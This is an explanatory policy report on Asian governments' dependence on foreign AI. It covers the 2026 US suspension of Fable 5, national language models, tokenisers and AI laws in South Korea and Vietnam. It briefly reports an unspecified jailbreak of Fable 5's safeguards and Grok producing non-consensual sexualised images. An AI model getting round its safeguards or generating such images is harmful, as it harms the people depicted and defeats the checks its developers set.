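A model that customers reach over the internet is the easiest layer to cut off. In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Both used the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had some safeguards removed and was available only to approved organisations. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. The company switched them off for all customers, as its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains. Its other models kept working.

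According to Anthropic, the order gave no specific details. The company understood that the concern was a "jailbreak", a way of getting past Fable 5's safeguards, and considered the jailbreak minor. Other accounts focus more on China. Business Standard's *Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI access, risks of dependence* cites reports that American officials believed a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*. Users had been without it for less than three weeks.

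This was the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). It was also a safety measure of a kind, which makes it awkward for governments that want stronger limits on dangerous models. To a foreign government such as Indonesia's, an American decision to withdraw an unsafe model looks the same as a decision to cut off foreigners. Anthropic supports giving the American government power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process. Such a process would be at least as useful to foreign governments, since it could give them notice and reasons.

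Access to the strongest models was already unequal before the order. In April, Anthropic gave an earlier version, Mythos Preview, to the American and British governments and around 50 mostly American companies and organisations, so that they could find flaws in their own software before attackers did. Australian agencies got briefings but not the model, according to Information Age's *Anthropic gives Mythos AI to Australia's cyber defenders*. In early June the company extended access to about 150 more organisations in 15 further countries. It didn't publish the list, but Business Today's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to India* names 14 countries reported by the Financial Times, which include Australia, India, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea but no Southeast Asian country.

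So restricted release left some of the region's governments without the strongest model for a time, and others possibly for longer:

- **Australia:** The government gained access to Mythos Preview in June, about two months after the American and British governments.
- **Japan:** The country also received access in June, according to The Yomiuri Shimbun's *Japan given access to Anthropic’s Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026).
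- **India:** CERT-In, the government's cybersecurity agency, was to receive access, along with the technology companies Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services.
- **South Korea:** Samsung, SK Hynix and SK Telecom got access. That is good for Korean industry but doesn't show that the government had the model.
- **Southeast Asia:** Singapore could be the unnamed fifteenth country, but there is no evidence that it or any of its neighbours had Mythos Preview in June.

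When the controls on Mythos 5 ended, Anthropic restored it first to a group of American organisations and was still discussing foreign partners with the US government. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 Sol to partners the administration had approved. In October Singapore signed an agreement with Anthropic on safety, model evaluation, responsible adoption and incident response, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens Singapore office, signs AI safety agreement with government* (2026). Joint evaluation might involve restricted models, but the agreement's stated subjects don't make clear whether it will.

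Governments without access still got some indirect protection. Many of the organisations using Mythos Preview maintain software used worldwide, so when they fix a flaw in a common operating system, computers in Vientiane are protected too once the update is installed. But these organisations don't check custom software, such as a payroll system that a local contractor wrote for one ministry.

Developers can also change what a model does without withdrawing it. Fable 5 passed certain questions on cybersecurity and biology to a different model, so a ministry's security team could be paying for the best model and getting answers from another. Anthropic also required that Fable customers' data be kept for 30 days to study jailbreaks. Customers had no part in deciding these measures, though they may be sensible safeguards.

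Open-weight models avoid most of these problems. The strongest ones come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the best closed American models. Once a ministry has downloaded one, the developer can't withdraw it, change it or see how people use it. But the ministry still has to trust the way the developer trained it. China's rules on "core socialist values" apply to services for the Chinese public, and a developer that trains its models with those rules in mind may pass the effects on to everyone who downloads them. Inspecting the parameters may not reveal this. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) points out that even full access to a model may not show why it gives a particular answer.

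### Data and applications

Governments already hold the data that matters most to them, such as tax, health and land records. The danger is that these records gradually leave government control as officials paste them into foreign chatbots or connect them to foreign services. A ministry can limit this by deciding which records may go to which system. It has much less say over the text foreign developers use to train their models, which is a serious gap for speakers of smaller languages.

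Many applications come from local companies, but these can run on foreign models without customers knowing. A Malaysian firm's tax chatbot may send every question to a model in the United States, and the firm's customers may learn this only when the model goes offline. After the June order, Mondaq advised companies to find every internal tool that called the suspended models, including tools that switch to the newest model automatically. A government could require its contractors to list the models each product uses and to show that the product still works with a different model.

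### A ministry's assistant

Suppose Malaysia's welfare ministry has an AI assistant that helps staff answer questions about benefits. It uses an open-weight model from a Chinese developer, and it runs in a Johor data centre owned by an American cloud company. The ministry's control varies a great deal by layer:

| Layer | What the ministry or its government controls | What it doesn't control |
|---|---|---|
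| Energy | Grid connection, tariffs and priority in a shortage | Backup power inside the building |
| Chips | How much capacity it rents | Supply, repair and replacement |
| Data centre | Planning, safety and environmental rules | Who may touch the machines, and who else uses them |
| Cloud services | Its settings, backups and contract | Suspension of its account, and foreign legal orders to the company |
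| Model | Which version it uses, and any further training | What the developer trained into it, and whether a successor appears |
| Data | Which records go in, and where it keeps copies | What someone with access to the machine could see while the model works |
| Application | Wording, tests and when a person must check an answer | Very little, if the ministry owns the code |

Even good encryption does not fully protect data in the cloud. Files can stay encrypted on disk, but a processor normally has to work on unencrypted data. Special hardware can shield that data from the cloud company, but users must then trust the chipmaker instead.

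If the Chinese developer stopped publishing models, the assistant would keep working but slowly become outdated. If the US government ordered the cloud company to stop serving the Malaysian government, the assistant could stop the same day, even though the building, the electricity and the records were in Malaysia. Malaysian police could enter the building, but they couldn't make the service run without the company's software and engineers.

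The ministry could recover within days if it had its own copies of the model, the records and the application, and somewhere else to run them. Finding somewhere else became harder in November 2026. An American cloud company can bring controlled chips into Malaysia without the new country licence as long as the shipments are reported. A Malaysian-owned data centre normally needs a licence, even to take over chips that are already in the country. The American rule therefore favours the supplier the ministry would be trying to leave. The practical fallback would be a smaller model on weaker, uncontrolled chips, though its answers would be somewhat worse.

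### The American and Chinese offers

The United States offers the best chips and models and the largest cloud companies. An executive order of July 2025 set up a programme to export them as complete packages. Buyers have to help keep the best chips from Chinese companies and accept some uncertainty about US policy. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that sorted countries into tiers and controlled exports of the parameters of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally replaced it in November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that the control on parameters has gone, but the June order showed that Washington could restrict a single model without it. These policies also lasted less time than it takes to plan and build a data centre.

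China's offer is cheaper to take up and requires less at the start. Its companies publish open-weight models and have been willing to work with local firms. Alibaba helped the Malaysian developer YTL AI Labs build its ILMU language models. Johor's investment agency has welcomed Huawei as a supplier of data-centre equipment, according to The Independent Singapore's *Johor positions itself as Malaysia's AI data centre hub* (2026). China's offer is weak on chips, because Chinese cloud companies abroad can't freely buy the best American ones and the November rule makes it harder to rent them.

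Most governments in the region would like to accept both the American and the Chinese offers. Tran, who studied South Korea, Singapore and India, argues that such countries delay commitments on purpose, because choosing too early could leave them with the wrong technology or shut them out of one of the two markets. Delaying still works for models, since a ministry can switch from a Chinese model to an American one within a day. It works much less well for chips, because the United States now treats a large Chinese customer as a reason to refuse a licence or at least to examine the application more closely. Nvidia had already told its cloud partners to limit Chinese customers to 49% of new business, according to the Financial Times.

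### Owning or choosing

The case for building AI at home got much stronger in June 2026, because a Korean model on Korean servers would have kept running that month. The Dong-A Ilbo concluded that South Korea should keep developing its own models and infrastructure for defence, government and other strategic sectors.

The difficulty with building AI at home is the cost. Alibaba alone has announced US$53 billion for AI and cloud infrastructure worldwide. South Korea can afford a credible national effort, at least for models somewhat behind the best, but Laos can't. Even South Korea would need foreign chip designs, so building at home removes the risk of a sudden cut-off but leaves the risk that new machines stop arriving while existing ones keep working.

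Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, doubts that a country has to own the whole AI stack to use AI on its own terms. At a summit in Jakarta in June 2026, she said that governments should choose technology for its performance, affordability, security and resilience, wherever it comes from, and should train their own officials to use and regulate it. Her Indonesian counterpart, Meutya Hafid, broadly agreed but also wanted the economic value to stay in the country, according to Marketing-Interactive's *Singapore and Indonesia call for a pragmatic approach to AI sovereignty* (2026). Barasa and Tay go further, arguing that access to frontier AI can itself strengthen sovereignty, since a state with weak technology of its own is not very independent in practice.

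This approach costs far less, and it would have worked reasonably well under the June order if a government had a second supplier ready in a different country from the first. A ministry that had moved from Anthropic to OpenAI as a precaution would have found OpenAI's newest model restricted in the same month by the government that issued the June order. Teo's principle of ignoring where technology comes from is sound for comparing products but a poor guide to resilience, because the supplier's government does consider where users come from.

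The two camps disagree less than they seem to about services that can't be interrupted. Barasa and Tay also want fallback capacity where continuity and trust matter most, and the Dong-A column also calls for several suppliers. An open-weight model running on a modest set of government-owned machines would satisfy both camps, and most of the region's governments could probably afford it.

Other critics of the managed approach argue that whoever owns the infrastructure collects the profits and makes the decisions. Judging by Ng's remark about spillover, they are right about profits in Malaysia. They are only partly right about power, since owning the buildings did not protect Malaysian operators from the November rule. A country would need to own the chip designs or the leading models to have that kind of power, and construction in Johor will not provide either.

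Singapore has tried buying a stake in a supplier. GIC, its sovereign wealth fund, led a US$30 billion funding round for Anthropic in February 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models*. Singapore will share in the profits if the company prospers. But four months after the funding round, Anthropic switched off Fable 5 everywhere, including Singapore.

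## National and regional language models

Singapore also pays for its own language model, as do South Korea, India and several of their neighbours. They do so partly to protect themselves against suddenly losing access to foreign models.

### Why governments pay for models

Foreign models can be very bad at small languages. Aulia, Dabeer and colleagues' *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) reports that Nemotron 3 Super, an open-weight model from Nvidia, scored 70.8 in Indonesian and 5.0 in Burmese on SEA-HELM, a set of tests that AI Singapore wrote with native speakers. Random guessing earns zero on these tests.

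Foreign models can also misread local culture. In *AI連何時會吃榴槤都懂！新加坡讓巨頭繞不過它*, Leslie Teo, who leads SEA-LION, told the Taiwanese journalist 何 that "yes" does not always mean agreement in much of Southeast Asia. A medical chatbot that mistakes a polite yes for consent could do real harm. In Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore makes AI more inclusive for Southeast Asia with Gemma 2*, his colleague William Tjhi blames such errors on training data that reflects the worldviews of "the West Coast and China".

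Governments were worried about access before the American order of June 2026. After meeting ASEAN's digital ministers in Hanoi that January, Japan's communications minister, Yoshimasa Hayashi, said many countries wanted a foundation for AI that "avoids excessive reliance on foreign systems", according to The Nation Thailand.

### How developers make a model

Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Making a model takes roughly five steps:

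1. The developers collect and clean a large amount of text.
2. They build a tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens.
3. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token over and over, and the training software adjusts its parameters to reduce the errors.
4. In post-training, the developers teach the model to follow instructions, using sample answers or a stronger "teacher" model that scores its attempts.
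5. They test it in each language and release it.

A team that trains from scratch does all of this itself. The cheaper route is to start from an existing open-weight model, usually keep its tokeniser, and repeat the third step with much less text, drawn from the region. Alibaba trained the Qwen3 model behind one version of SEA-LION on 36 trillion tokens, and the regional version needed only another 100 billion, according to TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). New training can overwrite old skills, so developers mix in English, mathematics and code, and some merge the parameters of different versions, as Nguyen, Qorib and Ng (2026) describe in *OpenSeal*.

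Adapting an existing model costs far less than training one from scratch. For the larger SEA-LION v4.8 model, further pre-training took 32 Nvidia H200 chips about 187 hours, and post-training took roughly 112 chips for a day. That makes about 8,700 chip-hours, or US$26,000 if a chip rents for US$3 an hour, excluding salaries, data and failed experiments, which cost far more. South Korea lends chips to the teams in its from-scratch competition, and officials put their rental value at about 40 billion won (US$30 million) per team for six months, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억*. That is over a thousand times the SEA-LION figure, although it covers many experiments as well as the final training run.

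Adapting an existing model is cheaper than training one from scratch, but it leaves a team dependent on the base model's developer. Nvidia supplied the base model, the teacher model, much of the training software and the chips for AI Singapore's v4.8. If Nvidia stopped publishing models, AI Singapore would need a different base for v4.8's successor. Many companies that publish base models also keep their training data private. Training from scratch solves both problems but still requires foreign chips.

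### What tokens cost

Reusing another model's tokeniser can raise costs for users. Tokenisers give common sequences of letters their own token, so most English words need only one. Text in a script that was rare in the tokeniser's training data breaks into fragments, in the worst case into single bytes, the units in which computers store text. The same passage then needs more tokens, and cloud companies charge by the token. It also takes up more of the context window, the limited number of tokens a model can handle at once.

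Take the sentence "I drink water", which in Khmer is ខ្ញុំផឹកទឹក. Khmer puts no spaces between words. A computer stores this sentence as 11 characters of three bytes each, so the worst case is 33 tokens. Cloudflare's *gemma-sea-lion-v4-27b-it* lists a SEA-LION model at US$0.35 per million input tokens, with a context window of 128,000 tokens. At those rates:

| Version of the sentence | Tokens | Price of reading it a million times | Copies that fit in the context window |
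|---|---|---|---|
| English, one token per word | 3 | US$1.05 | about 42,700 |
| Khmer, one token per word | 3 | US$1.05 | about 42,700 |
| Khmer, one token per byte | 33 | US$11.55 | about 3,900 |

Real tokenisers usually fall between the two Khmer rows. Aulia and colleagues found that Nemotron's tokeniser produces about five times as many tokens for Khmer, Lao and Tamil as SEA-LION's earlier one. At that ratio, a welfare manual that took 20,000 tokens with the earlier tokeniser would take 100,000 with Nemotron's, nearly filling the context window and leaving little room for questions. It would also cost five times as much to process.

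The SEA-LION team kept Nvidia's tokeniser because a new one would have meant changing parts of the model that Nvidia had already trained. The team admits that extra training text can't fully make up for keeping it. Tjhi had earlier praised Google's Gemma models for having a tokeniser that suits the region's languages, so a team can lose an advantage when it changes its base model.

### Singapore's SEA-LION

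SEA-LION appeared in 2023 with S$70 million (about US$55 million) in funding, according to iTnews' *Singapore to invest over $1.1 billion in public AI research*. The team trained its first model from scratch, then began building on open-weight models, including Meta's Llama, Gemma, Qwen and now Nemotron.

AI Singapore seems to be trying different suppliers' models, which is what Singapore's ministers recommend. Reports of its move to Qwen in November 2025 suggested that it was choosing sides. TechNode wrote that Singapore had dropped Meta, and AFPBB News' *中国の「トークン」海外展開、東南アジアの現地語AIモデルを後押し*, an article from a Chinese state news agency, called Qwen the only official flagship base. But AI Singapore built another version of the same generation on Gemma, with technical help from Google, as Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore* describes. Ten months later it released the Nemotron version.

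The v4.8 models have 30 billion and 120 billion parameters. Their training text covers English and at least ten regional languages, including Khmer and Lao. On SEA-HELM, the larger model scored 63.4 overall, against 49.3 for Nvidia's original model. Further training helped most in the languages where the original was weakest. The Burmese score rose from 5.0 to 31.4 and the Tamil score from 21.8 to 56.4, while Indonesian gained only 2.3 points. The Burmese score is still less than half the Indonesian score.

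AI Singapore developed both the model and the test, so the scores warrant some caution. The test covers only seven Southeast Asian languages, which do not include Khmer or Lao. A Cambodian ministry therefore can't use the scores to judge whether SEA-LION works in Khmer.

There is limited evidence of how much these models are used. *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows* (Baharudin, 2026) reports that developers had downloaded SEA-LION more than 200,000 times by June 2026, but a download may not lead to use. GoTo, a large Indonesian technology company, has adopted the model, which is probably stronger evidence.

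### South Korea's competition

South Korea's government-run competition takes the expensive approach of requiring entrants to train models from scratch, a rule that would exclude SEA-LION v4.8. The competition began in June 2025 and aims for models with about 95% of the performance of the world's best, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks*. In January 2026 the science ministry removed Naver Cloud, once a favourite, for fine-tuning foreign models, The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea’s sovereign AI project* reports.

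In August the ministry cut the field to LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage. It based 40 of the 100 points on benchmarks and the rest on the opinions of experts and users. It eliminated Motif, a startup whose model ranked tenth in the world on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis and first among those from outside the United States and China, according to The Korea Times' *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026). Officials said Motif's model was less usable than the others.

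The ministry also announced that Korea was catching up. On the same index, the gap between the best Korean model and the best in the world had narrowed from 19 points in January to 16 in August, when the scores were 47 and 63, according to 이, in *독자 AI모델 업스테이지·SKT·LG 3곳 다음 단계 진출*. But the Korean score of 47 belonged to Motif, the team that the ministry had just eliminated.

The surviving models are very large. SK Telecom's A.X K2 has 688 billion parameters, according to *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지* (안 and 서, 2026), and shared the top score on one mathematics test. LG's K-EXAONE 2.0 has 750 billion parameters and supports ten languages. But *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다* (이, 2026) reports that the model scored below Chinese models on expert knowledge in Korean. LG's November update, K-EXAONE 2.5, supports only Korean and English. LG reported large gains for this version but published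 no Korean-language scores.

In December, Korean models scored between 8 and 14 on a new version of the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 66 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to ITHome's *韩国政府宣称自研 AI 达海外付费服务九成性能，实测却与前沿模型最高差 58 分*. Scores on the old and new versions aren't comparable, so the Korean models did not necessarily get worse, but they are still far from 95%.

The government plans to respond with far more money, investing 4.7 trillion won (US$3.5 billion) in a separate frontier programme, of which 3.9 trillion would buy 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, according to The Korea Times' *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (2026). The programme is due to start in March 2027, a month after the ministry chooses the competition's two winners, as The Standard's *South Korea plans to develop US$3.5 billion frontier AI model* reports. The competition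 will shift towards industrial uses, but Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, finds it unclear how the government will divide the work between it and the new programme. Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, said that no expert could have predicted how quickly models would improve this year. His point is fair, but progress is just as hard to predict for the new programme.

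South Korea's government plans to launch a public service called AI for Everyone on 15 December. Three groups of companies are building it. Each must use its own Korean-trained models for at least half of the service and other Korean companies' models for at least another 30%. The science minister told the cabinet that the service reaches 90% of the performance of paid foreign services. President Lee Jae-myung asked why people would use it when what they already had was more convenient, according to OhmyNews' *'모두의 AI', 외산 유료 버전 90% 성능 무료로"... 15일 출시*.

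### India's state-backed models

India spreads its money more widely. Kotak Neo's *Government Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models Under IndiaAI Mission* reports that the government is backing 20 model proposals, 12 of them for large language models, and that developers had released five of the 20 when the responsible minister last reported to parliament. BharatGen, based at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, received the largest award, ₹9.9 billion (roughly US$100–120 million), according to The Tribune's *India's Sovereign AI BharatGen Secures Rs. 988.6 Crore under IndiaAI Mission*.

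Sarvam AI, a startup in Bengaluru, has the best-documented model, but its cost to taxpayers is unclear because sources disagree about the state's support. India's Press Information Bureau values the financial and computing support at ₹2.5 billion (roughly US$25–30 million). In Business Today's *Sarvam AI targets global inference players with Token Factory*, co-founder Pratyush Kumar says that Sarvam received none of this directly, because the government paid cloud companies to give startups a 40% discount on chips. Another paper from the Press Information Bureau puts the support at up to 25% of computing costs, while an unnamed source in Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* puts it at 100% for models like Sarvam's.

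Sarvam trained its 105-billion-parameter model from scratch and released it in February 2026. The model covers 22 Indian languages, according to *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?* (Dhruvaraj, 2026). *India's Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model* (Kanchwala) reports that Sarvam compares the improved November version with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheaper models, and charges ₹25 per million output tokens. The model can run on a single workstation chip.

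This aim is more modest than South Korea's, and probably more useful to a state government that wants to answer farmers' questions in Odia. But Kumar says that India imports most of the few trillion tokens it uses each day, so domestic models have a small share of the market.

### Other national models and the Khmer plan

YTL, an infrastructure and technology conglomerate, developed Malaysia's ILMU with Universiti Malaya and launched it in August 2025 with partners in online shopping, media and telecoms. Fulcrum's *Advancing Southeast Asia's AI Future Through Sovereign AI Models* calls ILMU the only Southeast Asian model built from scratch, and considers this the most sovereign approach. Both claims need qualifying, since SEA-LION was also built from scratch at first and YTL developed ILMU in partnership with Nvidia. Indonesia's Sahabat-AI is built on SEA-LION, so it depends on Singapore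 and, indirectly, on whichever foreign company made SEA-LION's own base model. Its developers are working with the Indonesian government on a platform for public services.

Several other developers have either adapted an open-weight model or trained their own from scratch. Thailand's Typhoon, from the technology arm of a banking group, started in 2023 from an open-weight French model. Taiwan's government-funded TAIDE started from Llama and concentrates on traditional Chinese characters and local content. Japan's National Institute of Informatics trained a 172-billion-parameter model from scratch in 2024. The Vietnamese company VinAI also trained a small model from scratch, but the American chip company Qualcomm bought its generative AI division in 2025. A country can lose a local developer through such an acquisition even if it keeps access to the models.

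Japan is also offering to help its neighbours. In October 2025 its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, proposed a joint AI initiative with ASEAN, and the two sides' digital ministers adopted a statement on it at a meeting in January 2026. At that meeting, Hayashi and Cambodia's telecommunications minister, Chea Vandeth, agreed to cooperate on a Khmer language model. The Nation Thailand describes Japan's approach as made to order, unlike the ready-made packages from the United States and China, but mentions no budget, base model or release date. Cambodia's control over the model will depend on who holds the parameters and training text. A good Khmer tokeniser might be the most valuable result, because later developers could reuse it.

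### Whether local models are safer

A local model might be safer if it recognised harms that foreign models miss, such as an insult that only makes sense in Malay. SEA-HELM now tests whether a model can tell harmful or culturally inappropriate material from acceptable material. Aulia and colleagues report these scores for SEA-LION v4.8 and for Nvidia's originals (Nemotron 3 Nano and Super):

| Language | Nvidia, 30 billion | SEA-LION, 30 billion | Nvidia, 120 billion | SEA-LION, 120 billion |
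|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.2 |
| Filipino | 32.8 | 37.9 | 45.2 | 41.9 |
| Indonesian | 54.4 | 46.1 | 55.2 | 49.3 |
| Malay | 27.3 | 24.6 | 21.4 | 34.7 |
| Tamil | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 65.6 |
| Thai | 56.7 | 45.8 | 30.4 | 32.3 |
| Vietnamese | 40.5 | 48.8 | 47.4 | 47.5 |

Regional training clearly did not make the models safer across the board. The smaller one got worse in Indonesian, Malay and Thai, and the larger one in Indonesian and Filipino. The jump in Tamil is impressive, but most of the scores are poor. Cultural knowledge is a different matter, since the larger model improved in all seven languages. Its cultural score in Indonesian rose from 48.8 to 67.9, so it learned more about Indonesia while becoming worse at spotting harmful Indonesian text. (The safety test measures a model's judgement of other people's text, which is only a rough guide to how often its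 own answers do harm.)

AI Singapore warns on the page for *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, released in May 2026, that the model "has not been aligned for safety" and that users should do their own safety training. A small company that wants a chatbot with good Thai probably won't have anyone who can do this. The evidence of safety is somewhat better for LG's model in South Korea, which evaluators there rated highly for reliability and risk management.

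A more convincing safety argument is that a local team can fix local problems, while a foreign company may ignore them. But governments can also put pressure on foreign companies. In late December 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began letting users create sexualised images of women and children without their consent. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines banned it and lifted the bans only when xAI restricted the feature. Fulcrum treats this as an example of the danger of depending on foreign models. However, the three countries got a safety fix without having a rival model to offer, though a small country such as Laos might not have managed this alone.

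### If foreign models are good enough

Frontier models now probably handle the region's bigger languages well enough that, for those languages, these programmes are solving a problem that has largely gone away. In Indonesian, Nvidia's original model came within 2.3 points of SEA-LION, and the best closed models are much stronger than Nvidia's. In South Korea, Chinese models beat a national one at Korean. It is much less clear that frontier models handle Burmese well, and SEA-HELM has no scores for Khmer or Lao.

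AI Singapore may be helping to close the gap. Leslie Teo told 何 that Gemini, Claude and Qwen all start to get better for the region once a regional ranking exists. If so, a public test helps everyone who uses those models and may be the best value in the programme, but it also gradually weakens the case for SEA-LION on quality.

Teo replies to the critics that sovereignty means having a choice. He says a team that has trained models can recognize when a supplier's marketing is misleading, refuse a high price and, in the worst case, build from scratch again. The first two advantages are real, but it is doubtful that building from scratch could replace frontier AI, given what South Korea is spending to catch up, though it could provide a basic fallback.

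This argument is stronger for keeping skilled people than for owning a national model. A downloaded copy of Qwen or Nemotron is already safe from a cut-off, but a ministry still needs people who can adapt the model, test it in the local language and repair it. It also needs text that foreign companies have little reason to collect, though communities may have their own views about who should control recordings of their speech. Cambodia or Laos could therefore start with good text, a suitable tokeniser and a public test, then pay for further training, which is cheap. South Korea and India can afford to go further, but much of the money for South Korea's frontier programme will still go to Nvidia.

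## National AI laws and voluntary rules

Passing a law costs far less than training a model, and a law can bind foreign companies as well as local ones. By late 2026, South Korea, Vietnam, Japan and Taiwan had general AI laws. China had narrower rules, and most other governments in the region relied on guidelines and on laws written for other purposes. Whether a country has a general AI law is a poor guide to how strict it is. Japan's law carries no penalties, while Singapore, which has no general AI law, can fine an online platform up to S$1 million for ignoring an order to deal with scams.

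### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's parliament merged about 20 competing bills into the AI Basic Act and passed it in December 2024, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act*. The act took effect on 22 January 2026. Concern about deepfakes was one reason for the law. Cho (2026) reports in *Could you be fined for AI content?* that police recorded 3,411 online sexual crimes in a year-long crackdown to October 2025, and that 35.2% of them involved deepfakes.

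The Act covers companies that develop AI and companies that build products on someone else's AI. It also covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. People who only use AI have no duties under the Act. AI used only for defence or national security is exempt. According to the American law firm ZwillGen, a company that modifies a model enough to change its performance significantly counts as a developer. A Korean startup that retrains an open-weight model may therefore take on more duties than it expects.

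In South Korea, a company that offers generative AI must tell users in advance that they are dealing with AI, and must label what the AI produces. An invisible watermark is enough for most output, but people must be able to recognise a deepfake. The company is exempt from some or all of these duties where the use of AI is obvious or purely internal, according to *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a guide by the Korean law firm Shin & Kim.

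Heavier duties apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in certain fields. CSET's translation of the statute, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, lists ten such fields, including drinking water, health care, nuclear plants, hiring and lending, and school assessment. The government can add others by decree. Companies must decide for themselves whether their product qualifies, but can ask the science ministry for a ruling. If it qualifies, they must manage its risks, explain its results as far as the technology allows, protect users, have people supervise it, and keep records for five years. The Act doesn't ban any use of AI outright.

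In January, ministry officials interpreted "high-impact" narrowly, to mean fully automated systems, and said that no Korean service yet qualified, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. On that reading, a bank could avoid the duties by having a clerk approve each of the AI's loan decisions, even if the clerk never refuses one. The privacy association IAPP notes that companies that only use AI don't need to take separate measures if the original developer has met its obligations.

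For frontier AI, the Act uses a threshold based on the total computing that went into training. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single piece of arithmetic, and the threshold is 10²⁶ of them. A system must also use state-of-the-art technology and be likely to affect basic rights widely, so computing alone is not enough. A common estimate of training computing is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

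Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Training a model with 32 billion parameters on 36 trillion tokens, the amount of text Alibaba used for Qwen3, takes about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, a fourteenth of the threshold. Adapting it with another 100 billion tokens, as AI Singapore did for SEA-LION, adds less than 0.3%. A model trained on 36 trillion tokens would need roughly 460 billion parameters to reach 10²⁶ FLOPs. Many of the largest models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only that fraction, so even South Korea's biggest national models may fall well short of the threshold.

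The threshold of 10²⁶ is ten times the European Union's. In January the ministry believed that no model in the world met the Act's criteria. The research group Epoch AI had estimated in 2025 that xAI's Grok 3 passed the threshold, so the ministry was probably relying on the other two conditions, or on the fact that developers rarely publish their computing figures.

A developer that qualifies must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and send the results to the ministry. A draft ministry notice also covered incident handling and set reporting deadlines, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out that a frontier model used in hospitals could fall under both the frontier and the high-impact duties.

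Foreign companies without a Korean office must appoint a local representative if they pass any of three thresholds: annual revenue of 1 trillion won (about US$680 million), AI revenue of 10 billion won, or an average of 1 million daily users in Korea. OpenAI and Google qualify, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (2026).

The ministry can inspect offices, demand records and order a company to stop breaking the rules. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about US$20,000), equal to about 16 minutes of revenue for a company with annual revenue of 1 trillion won. The Korea Herald reported that companies would be fined only for ignoring an order, but Shin & Kim and the Future of Privacy Forum both list failing to give advance notice and failing to appoint a representative as offences in themselves.

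The ministry has suspended fines and nearly all investigations for at least a year, except in serious cases such as deaths or human rights violations. The first year has therefore mainly tested how well companies understand the Act. By late September, they had sent the ministry's help desk 461 online questions, 212 of them about transparency (조, 2026, *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*). But only about ten had asked for a ruling on whether their AI was high-impact (Seoul Shinmun, 2026, *생명·안전 침해 땐 ‘AI 책임’ 부과*). The ministry is rewriting its high-impact guidelines and hopes to finish in January 2027.

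In November, critics were still complaining that the Act does not make clear who owes which duty. They also said it gives victims too little help when an AI system acts on its own and causes harm, according to 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*.

Legislators are amending South Korea's AI Basic Act without waiting for the guidelines. Amendments on public procurement and on help for people who struggle to use AI took effect in July, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026). *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) reports that members proposed nine more between 22 June and 3 August. One would let the state designate and manage models that threaten national security or public safety. Another would make companies set an AI agent's permissions in advance, and a third would add AI that assigns work to employees to the high-impact list. Others would loosen the labelling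 rules.

OhmyNews reports that in November the presidential AI committee told ministries to prefer amending existing laws to writing new ones, after members of the current parliament had proposed 477 bills mentioning AI, compared with 170 in the whole of the previous parliament.

### Vietnam

Vietnam's National Assembly passed an AI law in December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. The law covers foreign companies whose AI systems are used in Vietnam. Providers classify their own systems as high, medium or low risk. A system is high-risk if it could do significant harm to life, health, legal rights or national security, and medium-risk if it could mislead people who don't realise they are dealing with AI. All other systems are low-risk.

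Providers of medium- and high-risk systems must notify Vietnam's Ministry of Science and Technology through an online portal before launch. High-risk systems also need a conformity assessment, a check against the technical requirements. An approved outside body must assess systems on the prime minister's list, while providers of other high-risk systems can do the assessment themselves. Providers of high-risk systems must then keep records, allow for human supervision and report serious incidents. Foreign providers of these systems need a contact point in Vietnam, and where outside certification is compulsory they need a commercial presence or an authorised representative.

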